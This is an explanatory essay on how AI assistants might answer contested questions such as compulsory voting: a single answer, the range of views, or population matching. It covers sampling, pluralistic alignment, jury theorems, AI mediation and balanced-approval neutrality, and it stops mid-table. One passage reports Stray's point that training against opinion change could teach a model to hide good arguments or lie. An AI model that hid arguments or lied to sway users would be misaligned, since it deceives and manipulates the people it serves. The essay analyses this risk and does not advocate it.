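# How AI assistants should answer contested questions: one answer, the range of views, or the distribution of opinion

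## Contested questions and three ways an assistant can answer them

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and nobody has conclusively established an answer, such as "Should voting be compulsory?" Supporters expect compulsory voting to raise turnout and make parliaments attend to the whole electorate, while opponents argue that the right to vote includes the right not to. People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions like this, and their developers must either choose what form the answers should take or leave it to whatever the training process happens to favour.

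An assistant can answer a contested question in broadly three ways. A single answer commits to one position. A range answer sets out all the reasonable positions in the same response. Population matching gives each position as often as members of some population hold it. Suppose, for example, that 60% of adults in an invented country oppose compulsory voting and 40% support it.

Under the single-answer design, a user who asks whether voting should be compulsory might read, "No. Abstaining is a legitimate political choice, and the state should not fine people for it." A hundred users who ask the same question would all get essentially the same answer. That answer does not have to be the majority's position. A developer who went by the strength of the arguments could end up with yes, and one who looked for a compromise could end up with automatic registration and voluntary turnout.

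Under the range design, all one hundred users get the same response. They read that people disagree, then the main reasons for and against compulsion, and perhaps a remark that somewhat more people oppose it than support it.

With population matching, each user gets a plain yes or no, with reasons for that side only, and the chance of a no is 60%. Of a hundred users, about sixty get no and forty get yes, but none of them sees this split unless they compare answers. The number of noes has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or roughly five, so 55 or 66 would not be unusual.

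A user who asks only once therefore cannot tell a single-answer assistant from one that matches the population, because either could answer with a plain no. Asking ten times would nearly settle it, because a matching assistant gives ten noes in a row only about 0.6% of the time. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how practitioners inspect model outputs, complained that a single output can be misleading. One of them had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand.

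### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model can give different replies to the same question because its text is generated partly at random. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The software then draws one token at random, in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the model produces a marker that ends the response. Each complete response is called a sample.

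Suppose a model asked about compulsory voting starts its reply with "No" with probability 0.6 and "Yes" with probability 0.4, and that this first word determines which side the rest of the reply takes. Plain sampling then yields population matching. Operators can change this by adjusting a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the split stays at 60 to 40. At T = 0.5 it becomes 69 to 31, at T = 0.2 it is 88 to 12, and as T approaches zero every user gets "No". Even if a model's probabilities match the population perfectly, operators can therefore make it give everyone the majority view just by lowering the temperature.

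The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text, which does not always answer a request. In an example Jurafsky and Martin give from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, the request "Translate to French: The small dog" produced the output "The small dog crossed the road."

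Alignment training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on many thousands of requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, a person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model being trained to make the better response more likely and the other less likely. Developers now usually add a stage that rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but whether voting should be compulsory is not a question of this kind.

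How a model answers contested questions depends largely on what each training stage rewards. Pretraining penalises a model when its probabilities depart from the frequencies in its text, so if writers on the web say no to compulsory voting six times in ten, it pushes the base model towards the same split. Those writers are not the same group as the adults of the invented country. Preference alignment does not reward matching the frequencies in the text. It can shift nearly all the probability to two-sided replies if the people who judge the pairs mostly favour them, or to whichever confident reply wins most often if the judges mostly favour confident ones.

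### The definitions researchers use

The usual vocabulary for these designs comes from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a conference paper by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024). Pluralism here means a system's capacity to represent diverse human values and perspectives. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), still sorts the field by the 2024 paper's three kinds of pluralism.

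Sorensen and colleagues first distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer can be conclusively verified, or would be accepted by the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds. A reasonable answer needs only suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or the agreement of significant swaths of the population. Developers may add restrictions, for instance for safety. By this test, neither yes nor no is the correct answer on compulsory voting, because 60% is well short of an overwhelming majority and no experiment could verify a claim about what should be done. Both are reasonable because each has a large following. People disagree about how large the following must be and what to do when evidence and popularity conflict.

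The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window. The term comes from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the general public finds acceptable at a given time. In symbols, if x is the question and R is the set of reasonable question-and-answer pairs, the window W(x) contains every answer y for which (x, y) belongs to R. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it covers the whole window, as a range answer does. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output for x equals W(x). An assistant fails this test if it leaves out the case for compulsory voting or adds a position outside the window, such as that the state should compel only property owners to vote.

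Distributional pluralism is the technical name for population matching. A model has this property if, for any prompt x, it is about as likely to give each answer y as a reference population, the group of people whose opinions set the target. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where M is the model, H is the humans and g is the declared reference group. In their example, which uses invented figures, the question is whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and the population is split between expanding broadly (50%), expanding with exemptions (30%) and keeping current access (20%). An assistant that covers the range of views presents all three positions, while one that matches the population gives the first answer half the time. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a model that produces many different answers may still miss positions people hold, and that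 a model that nearly always gives the same answer may meet the definition if the population nearly always agrees.

Sorensen and colleagues don't list the single answer among their pluralisms because it is the default they argue against. They object that a model that picks one answer from the window may pick it idiosyncratically or with a bias. They also object that preference alignment, as commonly practised, fits models to an average of human preferences and so treats disagreement as noise. They suspect that alignment training moves models away from distributional pluralism, and offer some early measurements in support.

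Their remaining kind, steerable pluralism, is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a school of thought, a value or a culture. Formally, the model receives a question x and an attribute a, and its response must be consistent with a. If a user writes "Answer as a libertarian would: should voting be compulsory?", a steerable assistant argues from liberty and very probably says no. This is useful, but it applies only once a user has named a perspective, so it does not compete with the three designs. When someone asks the bare question, the assistant still has to commit to an answer, set out the range of views or sample from a population. Naming a perspective may not remove the choice either. Young voters disagree among themselves, so an assistant asked to answer as they would must still report the range of their views or sample from it.

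Sorensen and colleagues do not claim that one model can have all these properties at once, and they say that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. The voting example shows how. If every response is labeled "yes", "no" or "both", the invented population says yes 40% of the time, no 60% of the time and never says both. An assistant that always gives the range of views says both every time. Its total variation distance from the population (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap) is therefore 1. An assistant that always says no has a distance of 0.4. By this measure, the one-sided assistant is closer to the public than the two-sided one, but that result reflects the choice of measure as much as the assistants' behavior.

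However, a range answer can also state the distribution in words, by reporting that about 60% oppose compulsory voting. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares human and machine cognition, found that predicting how people's answers split is a separate ability from reproducing that split through repeated sampling. When its researchers ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ten times on each item, the answers varied much less than people's did. When they instead asked the model to state the distribution it expected from people, its estimate was closer to the human distribution than the repeated answers were in the vast majority of experiments.

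### Three levels at which answers can vary

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using "diversity" for different things: the variety of positions within one response, the variation among repeated samples from one model, and the variation among all the replies that users of all assistants receive. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, calls variety within a response "intra-response pluralism" and variety between responses "inter-response diversity".

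The table shows how the three designs score on the voting question. Entropy measures how unpredictable the stance of the next sample is. It is zero bits if every sample takes the same stance and one bit if the samples split evenly between two stances.

| Design | Positions within one response | Stances across a hundred samples | Entropy across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 100 no | 0 bits |
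| Range answer | 2 | 100 both | 0 bits |
| Population matching | 1 | about 60 no, 40 yes | 0.97 bits |

An assistant that gives the range answer presents both positions to every user, so views vary within each response but not across the hundred responses. A researcher who measures only entropy across samples therefore cannot distinguish this assistant from one that says no to everybody.

Population matching has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It provides variety across users, but it can also give the same user inconsistent answers. Dhingra observes that people expect an assistant to be consistent with them personally, even where variety across users is welcome. A user who asked a matching assistant the voting question twice would get opposite answers 48% of the time.

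Variety across all users is another separate quantity, because people use different products. If half the public had an assistant that always said no and the other half had one that always said yes, each assistant would be uniform, but the public as a whole would hear both sides. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists such diversity across systems as one way to approximate neutrality, alongside presenting all reasonable views within a response. It works only if the products differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and looked at the 50 most similar responses to each request. If each model's answers had been distinct from the others', those 50 would all have come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

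Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much that work establishes. They argue that its best-known example, in which metaphors about time fall into just two clusters, does not fit the data, and that its baseline for similarity, a comparison with responses to unrelated prompts, is too easy to exceed. They also find that its call for remedies in training does not follow from its evidence, since changing the prompt already raises the measured variety. Their re-test of the metaphor example also produced range answers. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. They counted the ideas with an effective number, which converts entropy into the equivalent number of equally common options, and got 6.23. But 132 of the 750 responses listed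 several metaphors instead of one, and most of these lists came from five models. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86 and 85% used a river, so most of the apparent variety between responses came from the minority that listed several metaphors.

Researchers also have to decide which differences between answers count. Two answers that give the range of views on compulsory voting can present the same two positions in almost entirely different sentences. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) proposes counting a difference only if a human user would find it meaningful, which depends on the task. In problem solving, the method may vary, but the final answer should not.

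These choices affect whether an assistant counts as having "collapsed", the term researchers use for a loss of variety after training. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares answers from 105 models, credits the earliest description of "mode collapse" in preference-trained models to a writer known as Janus. Later authors have defined the term more precisely, in ways that favour one level over another. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) defines "majority-default collapse" as concentrating probability on one option when the reference population gives substantial weight to others, and it treats a population as divided if no option exceeds 60%. The most common answer in the invented country has exactly 60%, so the country counts as divided, and an assistant that told everyone no would have collapsed by this definition.

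An assistant that gives everyone both sides is harder to classify. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that on controversial questions, base models of the Llama 2 generation mostly said yes or no, while the aligned models mostly presented both sides and gave more similar responses across samples. They interpret this as variety moving from the set of samples into the single response. Someone who wants the samples to reflect how people divide would see the same change as a loss, even if they agreed with every measurement. Counting stances also cannot settle the factual question of whether the two-sided response contains all the useful arguments from the separate yes and no responses.

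## The case for giving one answer

Anyone who wants an assistant to commit to one position has to say which one. It could be the position most people hold, the one with the strongest reasons behind it, or a compromise worded so that nearly everybody can accept it. The case for each rests on different arguments, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

### The majority's answer

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly. The voters must also judge independently, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as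 the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, that chance approaches 0.

If each of an odd number n of voters is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. When each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 63% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84%. With 1,001 voters, the expected number of correct votes is about 551, with a standard deviation of √(1,001 × 0.55 × 0.45), or roughly 16. A correct majority needs only 501 votes, which is more than three standard deviations below the expected number, so the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

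If these conditions held for contested questions, an assistant could do very well by repeating whatever most people think. Preference training already pulls models towards replies that most raters like, so a developer might use the theorem to defend current practice.

But the result depends heavily on voters judging independently. Suppose each of the 1,001 voters has a one-in-five chance of repeating a newspaper that is itself right 55% of the time, and otherwise judges alone as before. Each voter is still right 55% of the time. But when the newspaper is right, about 64% of the voters are right (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55), and when it is wrong, only 44% are (0.8 × 0.55). With so many voters, the majority almost always agrees with the newspaper, so it is right about 55% of the time, the same as a single voter, even though about four in five voters judge for themselves.

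This problem is extreme with repeated samples from one model. A developer who asks a model the same question 1,001 times and keeps the most common reply learns which reply that model is most likely to give. Taking more samples makes that estimate more reliable but does not add more judges.

The theorem also applies only if the question has a correct answer. Part of the dispute over compulsory voting is factual, such as whether compulsion raises turnout among the poor, and there the opinion of a large and varied crowd may well be informative. The rest concerns how much weight the freedom to abstain deserves. Someone who thinks that moral questions have true answers can still apply the theorem there, but has no independent way to check whether people are right more than half the time. Large majorities once accepted that women should not vote. If p, the chance that a voter is right, was below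 one half on that question, adding voters made the majority less likely to be right.

A defender of majorities can appeal to fairness instead of truth. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. This is a good reason to settle elections by majority, because an election has to produce one result that binds everyone. When a user asks an assistant for its view on compulsory voting, the answer need not bind anybody, so this reason does not apply.

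When people rank three options, there may be no majority answer to report, as Condorcet showed. Suppose a third of the public ranks compulsory voting first, automatic registration second and no change last. Another third ranks registration first, then no change, then compulsory voting, and the remaining third ranks no change first, then compulsory voting, then registration. Two thirds then prefer compulsory voting to registration, two thirds prefer registration to no change, and two thirds prefer no change to compulsory voting. An assistant asked for the majority's view could defend any of the three, depending on the order in which it compared them.

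### The best-supported answer

An assistant could instead commit to the position with the better arguments, however many people hold it. One objection is that capable people have weighed the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. Epistemologists have written extensively about how such disagreement should affect a person's confidence. They usually discuss disagreement between peers, meaning people who have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

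David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the example of two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who each work out what everyone at their table owes for a restaurant meal. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident and consider the friend's figure about as likely as their own. The first friend should keep favouring $43 only if he has some reason to think the other made a mistake. His own calculation cannot be that reason, because the disagreement has put its reliability in doubt.

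Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) proposes a rule for how confident a person should be in their own answer when someone disagrees. Before thinking the question through, the person can estimate how likely they are to be right if the two disagree. If they then do disagree, that estimate should be the person's confidence in their answer. Between peers, it is one half. Elga argues that otherwise a person could conclude that they were a better judge than a peer without checking any answers. If they gave their own verdict a 70% chance in each of a hundred disagreements, they would expect to have been right in about seventy.

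Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, replies that this overlooks the evidence the two people were judging. Suppose the evidence for a claim warrants 30% confidence, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, they end up at 80%, which would be an odd thing to call reasonable when the evidence still favors the opposite conclusion. Kelly holds that people should base their beliefs on both the original evidence and what other people's opinions indicate about it. Someone who read the evidence correctly may therefore have to change their confidence less than someone who misread it. He accepts that the opinions of very many independent peers can outweigh one's own reading of the evidence.

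These views lead to different advice about compulsory voting. Suppose an adviser weighs the arguments and is 80% confident that voting should be compulsory, but then learns that equally good judges are evenly split. On Christensen's and Elga's views, the adviser's confidence should normally fall to somewhere near 50%, and a flat yes would then misstate it. On Kelly's view, the adviser may stay closer to 80% if the arguments support that much confidence.

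Elga makes an exception to his rule for disputes such as the one over abortion. He argues that these involve many other disagreements, which give each side grounds, apart from the question at issue, for rating the other as less reliable. Neither side then counts the other as a peer, so neither has to revise its view. The exception probably covers much of politics, including compulsory voting, where people also disagree about liberty, civic duty and what elections are for. But it lets advisers on both sides stay confident, so it doesn't help a user choose between them.

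Kelly's view leaves the user in a similar position. An adviser who has judged the evidence badly may report the same confidence as one who has judged it well, and a user who could tell them apart would hardly need either. So even if advisers are entitled to keep their view, that doesn't mean anyone else should defer to them. A language model learned the arguments from text written by the people who disagree, and people's ratings then shaped how it presents them, so counting its verdict as one more independent opinion would count some of the same judgements twice.

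A track record would help, and on problems with checkable answers models have one. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that success on such problems cannot establish that a model reasons well where no answer is objectively correct. He reviews 1,980 simulated discussions, each among five language-model agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The agents' manners were as good as people's: they justified their claims and engaged with one another respectfully. To measure the reasoning itself, Flechtner uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a set of considerations and rank a set of policies. For each pair of participants, researchers then compare how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are:

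DRI = 1 − 2 × (average over all pairs of |similarity of considerations − similarity of preferences|)

The index compares two rank correlations for each pair of people, one for their considerations and one for their policy rankings. If the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.6, the gap is 0.2 and the index for that pair is 0.6. The index is high when people agree about policies to the same degree that they agree about considerations, so a group can score high without agreeing on a policy. Among the model agents, discussion raised the index only slightly, and mostly on tractable topics rather than ethically contested ones. This is indirect evidence about a single assistant's verdicts, because the index measures a group's coherence and not whether its conclusions are sound. Still, it gives little support to the idea that fluent, balanced-sounding argument from a model is a sign of good judgement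 on questions of value.

### When somebody has to decide

Much of the appeal of a single answer is practical. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. She already knows the considerations on each side, and they are why she is asking. A careful list of them would not help her decide. She needs somebody willing to weigh them and say which choice is better in her case.

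Decisions also have deadlines. If a school board has to settle its phone policy by September, making no rule is still a policy, because it leaves pupils free to use their phones. An adviser who declines to recommend anything leaves the choice to the board members, who may have had only an evening to think about it.

These are good reasons to recommend something but weaker reasons to leave out the alternatives. A surgeon can advise an operation and still describe what happens without one. The best response to the daughter might briefly set out both sides and then recommend one. Such a response loses much of the difference between a single answer and a range answer. To defend the single answer, someone has to show that including the other side does harm, perhaps by making the advice harder to find or by making a well-supported conclusion look like a matter of taste.

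Another argument for giving one answer is consistency. Two sisters who describe the same situation to the same assistant should not receive opposite advice because of a random draw. Sorensen and colleagues, who favour pluralism, accept that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. This counts against population matching but not against presenting the range of views, which also treats the sisters alike. A single answer also lets users check whether the assistant applies its principles consistently. If it defends a protest on the grounds that people may block roads for a cause, users can check whether it applies that principle to protesters on the other side. A list of views commits the assistant to much less, so users have less to check.

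### A compromise that most people can accept

The case for a compromise answer is that people with different views can all endorse it, which matters when they have to act together. This case doesn't depend on the majority being right or on the assistant having judged the arguments correctly. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built two systems on the idea of compromise, both with the 2022 language model Chinchilla.

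In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues recruited people in the UK and put them in groups of four or five. Each member wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to renationalise the railways. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions. A second model, the reward model, used each member's opinion to predict how strongly that member would agree with each draft. A formula from welfare economics combined these predictions into a group score for each draft, and the system returned the highest-scoring draft.

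The formula has one adjustable number, α, which sets how much the system minds leaving somebody unhappy. For predicted agreement scores u₁ to uₙ it is

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The formula gives the ordinary average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the least satisfied member's score matters. Suppose the members of a group of five would score one draft 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 out of 7, and would all give another draft a 5. A system with α = 0 picks the first draft because its average is higher, 6 against 5, while a system that uses only the lowest score picks the second. In principle, then, α determines whether the group overrides its dissenter. Bakker and colleagues compared several settings and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the least satisfied member's agreement, so their experiment doesn't show that the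 choice of α matters much in practice.

The system found agreement that the groups had not started with. In about half the rounds, members started on different sides. In 40.8% of those rounds, at least one of the system's statements won at least mild agreement from every member. Participants also rated its best statement above the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, although those members had been giving their own views rather than looking for common ground.

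In one example of such agreement, which Bakker and colleagues picked at random, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. Two thought the limits were mostly fine, and the third wanted them lowered because of pollution and road deaths. According to the statement, current limits are appropriate, enforcement near schools should be stricter, and people should be educated about the effects of driving too fast. The statement includes the third person's reasons, but its answer on lowering the limits is no.

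Tessler, Bakker and colleagues extended the method in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) and called the result the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members now ranked the drafts and criticized the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write revised statements. A simulated election replaced the welfare formula: the reward model predicted how each member would rank 16 drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings.

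In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so the comparison does not show that the machine would beat a professional mediator.

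Members' opinions also moved closer together. The difference in size between a group's two sides grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Human mediators brought members together to a similar degree in the rounds they won, which suggests that the process of private mediation may matter more than the machine.

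Tessler and colleagues tested whether compromise statements neglect minority views. They used numerical representations of the text to place every opinion and statement on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing, then estimated how much each side had influenced the statements. Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the criticisms. But people's own views shifted more often toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, than toward the minority, which grew in 20 to 26%.

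No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, but it has drawn a lot of criticism, some of it about why participants liked the statements. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied in *Science* in 2025 that people may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective and misunderstood its design choices, according to *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, a summary from the philosophy research group MINT. This is plausible because participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, and high ratings alone cannot rule it out.

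Other critics doubt that a system should aim at agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the tool gives people a secondary role in the process. Tessler and colleagues had already conceded part of this, noting that a group statement can describe a spread of opinion and that members may endorse it as a fair record of where they still disagree. Such a statement is close to an answer that gives the range of views.

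The protection for minorities may also depend on the small groups and the round of criticism. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarise 1,000 opinions at once, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

This task is harder for an assistant that answers strangers, because it has no group to consult. Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members rated the resulting statements about as highly for quality but agreed with them less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale. The difference is modest, but it suggests that part of the appeal of a compromise comes from having contributed to it. People who are given a ready-made compromise have not contributed to it and cannot send it back for revision.

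### One company's answer for everyone

The main objection to all three versions is that one company's choices about training could move public opinion on many questions at once. A popular assistant gives its answer to millions of people in private, often when they are making up their minds, and there is experimental evidence that such answers can shift opinions. Readers of a newspaper columnist who opposes compulsory voting, by contrast, also see other columnists. Sorensen and colleagues also point to research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system. This increases unfairness because a person whom the system misjudges gets the same wrong decision from all of them.

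The objection is a particular problem for anyone who defends the majority's answer with the jury theorem. In the earlier calculation, the crowd lost its advantage once each voter had a one-in-five chance of repeating the same newspaper. An assistant could have the same effect. If enough people adopt its answers, the majority opinion it reports will partly reflect its own earlier answers, and will be a worse guide to the truth than the majority opinion before anyone asked it.

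A natural reply is that users can compare several assistants, made by companies with different interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models this argument mathematically. In the model, a user must choose an action without knowing everything relevant, and several AI providers have information she lacks. Each provider wants to influence her choice, and none has to share her goals.

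The central assumption is that the providers' biases can cancel. Suppose a doctor consults two assistants, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each assistant's goal scores a drug by the patient's health, exactly as the doctor would, but adds 0.2 if its sponsor makes the drug. If the two companies make all the relevant drugs, averaging the two assistants' goals adds 0.1 to every drug's score. Because every drug gets the same bonus, the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would, although neither assistant's goal does.

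In general, the user's goals must lie close to some weighted average of the providers' goals. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. Geometrically, the user's goals lie within ε of the convex hull of the providers' goals, apart from a constant shift. The weights need not be equal, and nobody has to know them.

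In the simplest version of the game, the user tests all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its assistant alone, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant. If she does worse at all, any provider could win her over by offering the perfectly aligned assistant. Since none of them gains by doing so, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one the aligned assistant would produce. The present outcome must therefore also score at least as high on the weighted average of their goals. For every outcome, the score on that average is within ε of the score on her own goals, so the present outcome can be at most 2ε worse for her.

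Collina and colleagues tested the assumption using people's answers to American surveys on subjects such as race, gender and climate, and the answers of nine language models. For each of 50 randomly chosen respondents per survey, they looked for the weighted combination of models that best predicted the person's answers to questions not used in the fitting. The best combination consistently beat the best single model, and the prediction error generally fell as they added models.

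This supports the assumption only in part. The theorem requires a bound that holds for every action and state, but the test measured average error. The most successful method also let the weights sum to less than one, so some of its advantage may come from cautious predictions rather than from biases that cancel out. The models in this test also didn't compete for users. Collina and colleagues simulated competition separately, in small games with at most five or six providers, and the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts.

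If every assistant leans the same way on a question, combining their answers will not remove the lean, however the answers are weighted. It is uncertain whether today's assistants differ enough to avoid this problem. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that models from different companies give similar responses, though Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how strong that evidence is. In the simulated discussions that Flechtner reviews, groups of model agents began with about a third of the diversity of perspectives found in human assemblies.

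Even where the assumption holds, the theorem protects the user's interests but doesn't guarantee a variety of answers. Collina and colleagues point out that, in the version where she uses only one assistant, an equilibrium remains an equilibrium if all the other providers copy the one she chose. She could therefore be well served in a market where every assistant gives the same reply. Their model also assumes that she can compare the assistants accurately, which is far more than most people do before choosing one. And it takes her goals as given, so she lacks only information. Someone who cannot decide whether compulsory voting violates a freedom or protects equality is unsure what her goals should be, and assistants that compete to serve her existing goals cannot settle that for her.

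## The case for presenting the range of reasonable views

A range answer gives such a person the reasons on each side and lets her weigh them, which its defenders regard as its main advantage. How much the freedom to abstain matters compared with equal turnout is a question about her own values, and an assistant that simply says no has answered it for her. If she doesn't know the debate, she may not notice that the reply contained a value judgement.

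An assistant can influence users and still leave the decision to them. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, considers what would happen if developers penalised a model whenever a user's opinions changed over a conversation. The model would learn to hide good arguments, or even to lie, to stop people from changing their minds when they should. Stray accepts persuasion through better facts and arguments, but he objects to manipulation, which can include omitting key information or perspectives. A one-sided answer is open to that objection even if its conclusion is right.

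Defenders also expect people to think better when they see the reasons on both sides. Sorensen and colleagues argue that considering several judgements encourages people to deliberate instead of going with their first reaction. They are especially concerned about advice, where models often sound confident while contradicting themselves, and users' judgements shift in response. For example, a reader might oppose compulsory voting because he thinks nobody should have to endorse a candidate. If the answer mentions that supporters would let voters hand in a blank ballot, he has to drop his objection or improve it. An answer that gave only his own side's reasons would not have shown him the weakness in his objection.

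Developers have their own reason to prefer this design, since it doesn't require them to choose among defensible values. Stray doubts that any product designer could settle the right position on every issue in every country. His example is the question of which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. According to research by Emillie de Keulenaar, models' answers depend on whether the question is in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Speakers of both languages should presumably get the same answer, but a company that chose either country would be taking sides in a territorial dispute. Stray doesn't object to companies selling assistants with an open political stance, but he thinks this is not enough. He argues that it directs people to assistants that already agree with them, and that any widely used assistant still needs acceptable defaults for questions its developers never foresaw.

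Even when an assistant presents a range of views, its developers still have to decide which positions to include, which arguments to give for each and how much space each gets. Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality isn't feasible. Stray proposes letting the people who hold the positions judge the resulting answer.

### Maximum equal approval

Under Stray's rule, an assistant asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage of each side approving. He calls this the answer of maximum equal approval. To find it, researchers survey people on each side about whether a draft fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the text they wanted. The rule is modeled on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors look for wording that all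 the major participants in a dispute accept as an accurate account of their own views.

This standard is easier to meet than the one in the Habermas Machine experiments, where people rated how much they agreed with a group statement. Under Stray's rule, an opponent of compulsory voting can approve of an answer on the subject without changing their view.

Suppose an assistant has two draft answers to the voting question. Draft A argues mainly against compulsion and adds a sentence about turnout. Draft B gives each side a paragraph. A survey finds these levels of approval:

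| Draft | Opponents who approve | Supporters who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| B | 62% | 60% | 2 points |

In the invented country, where 60% are opponents, draft A would please 69% of the public and draft B only about 61%. A developer who maximised overall approval would choose A. Stray's rule favours B, because A is more popular overall but would leave most supporters feeling misrepresented. Equal approval alone isn't enough, though. If a third draft refused to discuss the subject and 20% of each side approved of it, the rule would reject it because both sides prefer B.

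Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, express the rule formally. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval of answer y to prompt x. The Pareto frontier P(x) contains every answer that no alternative beats, meaning that nothing else would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The rule picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest imbalance:

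y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

If approval varies smoothly from one possible answer to the next, and each side likes some answers better than the other side does, exactly one answer on the frontier has equal approval from both sides. A small set of drafts may not include such an answer, and then the choice of draft can depend on how imbalance is measured. Suppose one draft on the frontier scores 90 with one side and 60 with the other, while a second scores 50 and 61. The formula picks the second draft because its gap is smaller, although one side loses 40 points and the other gains only one. A rule that maximised the lower of the two scores would pick the first draft. In their data, Stray and colleagues found that such alternatives mostly selected the same answers.

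They tested the rule on 20 American controversies, including abortion, gun control and student debt. For each one, they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heavily charged, and collected eight answers to every question. Five were different models' default answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each by how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Average approval runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 corresponds to "agree".

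| Answer | Approval on the more conservative side | Approval on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
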